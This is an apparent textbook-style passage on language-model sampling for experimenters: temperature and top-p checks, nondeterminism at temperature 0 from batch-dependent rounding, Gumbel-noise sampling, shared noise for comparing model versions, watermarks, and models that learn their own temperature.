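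The experimenter can check truncation in the same way by returning to T = 1 and setting top-p to 0.8. X's probability of 88% exceeds 0.8 on its own, so X should be the only answer sampled. If the service still reports 88% for X, it computes the reported values before truncation.

vLLM, an inference program for open-weight models, can return logits or log-probabilities, either raw or processed, depending on a setting. Someone who downloads a dataset of log-probabilities needs to know which option its creators chose.

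### Why temperature 0 does not fix the output

The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested still varied from run to run at T = 0, although greedy decoding should always produce the same text from the same prompt.

A language model computes its logits through an enormous number of additions. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

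*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the order of additions changes between requests because a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size varies. The usual software divides its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a prompt's logits depend slightly on how busy the server is. Processing the same batch twice would give the same result, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

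Horace He and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When they switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

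The differences can be large enough to affect research results. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding while changing the number and type of processors and the batch size. Accuracy varied by as much as 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating in 32-bit precision instead of the usual 16-bit removed most of the variation.

Small numerical errors in the logits affect a single choice most at temperature 0. Suppose rounding changes the logit gap between two options from +0.01 to −0.01. At T = 1, the probability of the first option falls from 50.25% to 49.75%, which no ordinary experiment would detect. At T = 0, it falls from 100% to 0%. An experimenter who sees an agent change its choice at T = 0 should therefore check for a near-tie before looking for a change in preferences.

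Numerical errors also affect log-probabilities, so they can vary slightly between requests even though reading them involves no sampling. Reading them ten times for the same prompt shows how much they vary. The variation is usually negligible when the options are far from tied.

Fixing the order of addition slows generation. In one test by He and colleagues, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with their first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. Later in 2025, the developers of SGLang, an inference program, reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version, and vLLM also added a batch-independent mode. People who run open-weight models themselves can use these fixes, but customers of a commercial service can use them only if the provider offers them.

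### Sampling as added noise

Drawing a token from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to the scores and taking the largest:

$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and *u*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token. The noise *g*ᵢ then has a Gumbel distribution, the same lopsided bell curve as the noise in reward predictions that produced Boltzmann choices.

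With two options, the method picks X when Y's advantage from the noise, g_Y − g_X, is less than X's lead in the scaled scores, (z_X − z_Y)/T. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables falls below any number *d* with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Substituting (z_X − z_Y)/T for *d* gives the one-token softmax rule exactly.

This description separates the model's effect on a choice from the effect of chance. Suppose the logits of X and Y are 2 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the noise is 0.1 for X and 1.4 for Y. The agent chooses X because its total is higher, 2.1 to 1.4. After an update, the logit of X falls to 1. With the same noise, the agent chooses Y, 1.4 to 1.1. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the changed logit caused the changed choice. With fresh noise each time, the agent might have switched even if the update had left the logits unchanged.

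Each token must keep its own noise value when the probabilities change. Suppose a program instead draws one random number and adds up the probabilities of a list of tokens, in order, until the total reaches that number. The list is C, A, B with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and the number is 0.52, so the program picks B. An update then raises C to 20% and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. With the same random number, the program now picks A, even though A has not become more likely relative to B.

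If the Gumbel noise is the same before and after an update, the winning token can change from *j* to *k* only if *k*'s score rose relative to *j*'s. Michael Oberst and David Sontag (2019) called this property counterfactual stability. So when a token changes, either the difference between the two tokens' logits has changed or the experimenter has changed T.

### How much shared noise saves

If an agent picks X 88% of the time before an update and 73% after it, and the experimenter samples each version independently, their choices differ in 32% of pairs, with switches in both directions. If both versions share the same random noise, their choices differ in only 15% of pairs, and every difference is a switch from X to Y. The average difference is 15 percentage points with both methods, but shared noise removes most of the random variation around it, so the experimenter needs 58% fewer pairs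 for the same precision.

Shared noise reduces the number of pairs needed by a larger percentage when the effect is smaller. If the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.9 instead of from 2 to 1, the reduction is about 95%. The method is useful for plans, reasoning traces and tool use, where nobody can add up the probabilities of all the possible strings. Experimenters who can read the logits of a one-token choice don't need it.

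Nina Corvelo Benz, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shared sampling noise on longer outputs in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025). They compared language models on standard benchmarks, once with independent noise and once with the same Gumbel noise for every model. The first version of the paper reported that shared noise needed up to 40% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. A later version, with more model families and benchmarks, reported up to 75% fewer. The saving depends on how similar the models are.

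When two runs share the same sampling noise, the similarity this creates between them tends to fade within a text. Once the runs have written different tokens, they continue from different contexts. If one run inserts an extra word, the noise for the tenth position also applies to a different part of the sentence in each run. An experimenter studying an agent could limit the problem by restarting the noise at each step in the environment, so that a change of wording in one step does not misalign the noise in the next.

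Shared noise leaves each model's own choice probabilities unchanged, so it is safe for comparing averages but not for counting wins between pairs of replies. If two models each write a good reply half the time, each beats the other in a quarter of comparisons under independent noise. Under shared noise, they might succeed and fail together, so neither would ever win. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, with more than two models, the choice between shared and independent noise can change the ranking by win rate even with unlimited samples.

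If an experimenter has a transcript and the logits at each position, they can sample random noise that would have led the model to choose the same tokens, then replay that noise in a modified model. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) used this method to study what a model would have written if its knowledge had been edited or its internal activity steered. The replayed texts often changed in ways unrelated to the purpose of the edit. Many sets of noise fit the same transcript, so the experimenter should replay several and report how often the choice changes.

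All this requires control of the sampler, so in practice experimenters need an open-weight model. SGLang's deterministic mode generates Gumbel noise from a seed that the user supplies with each request. OpenAI lists no seed setting for its main interface.

On a commercial service, the noise may not be independent between requests. Some watermarks, which mark text as machine-written, replace the random Gumbel noise with noise calculated from a secret key and the preceding tokens. In the simplest version, the same prompt always gets the same noise, so a thousand repetitions contain no more information than one. Others, for instance, shift the logits. Anthropic announced on 3 November 2026 that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, but that text sampled at a non-default temperature might not. An experimenter who compares the default temperature with another on that model may therefore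 also be changing the watermark.

### Models that learn their own temperature

Some models choose their own temperature instead of leaving it to the experimenter. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) added a small layer to a language model that chooses a temperature for each reply or each token. They trained it on preferences between replies sampled at different temperatures. On a mixture of mathematics, general instructions and story writing, the layer did better than any single fixed temperature. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes AutoDeco, which predicts both a temperature and a top-p value at every token and can respond to a written request for more or less random output.

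In such a model the temperature depends on the context *h*, and the log-odds between two tokens are

$$\log\frac{P(X\mid h)}{P(Y\mid h)}=\frac{z_X(h)-z_Y(h)}{T(h)}$$

When two options have a logit gap of 2, the model picks the better one with probability 98% in a context where it chooses a temperature of 0.5, and 73% in one where it chooses 2. This difference in randomness is part of the agent's policy, as the logits are. If the experimenter forces T to 1 in both contexts, the choices become equally random but no longer follow that policy.

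Experimenters can add their own temperature by dividing the model's final log-odds by a second number, and the one-token rule holds for that number. They should not try to recover the logits by multiplying the observed log-odds by an assumed fixed T. After an update, they should compare both the logits and the learned temperatures with their earlier values. If only the temperatures have risen, the added randomness comes from the layer that sets them. This describes how the model produces its choices, but it does not determine the scale of the agent's reward, because training could have taught the layer to set higher temperatures where less was at stake.
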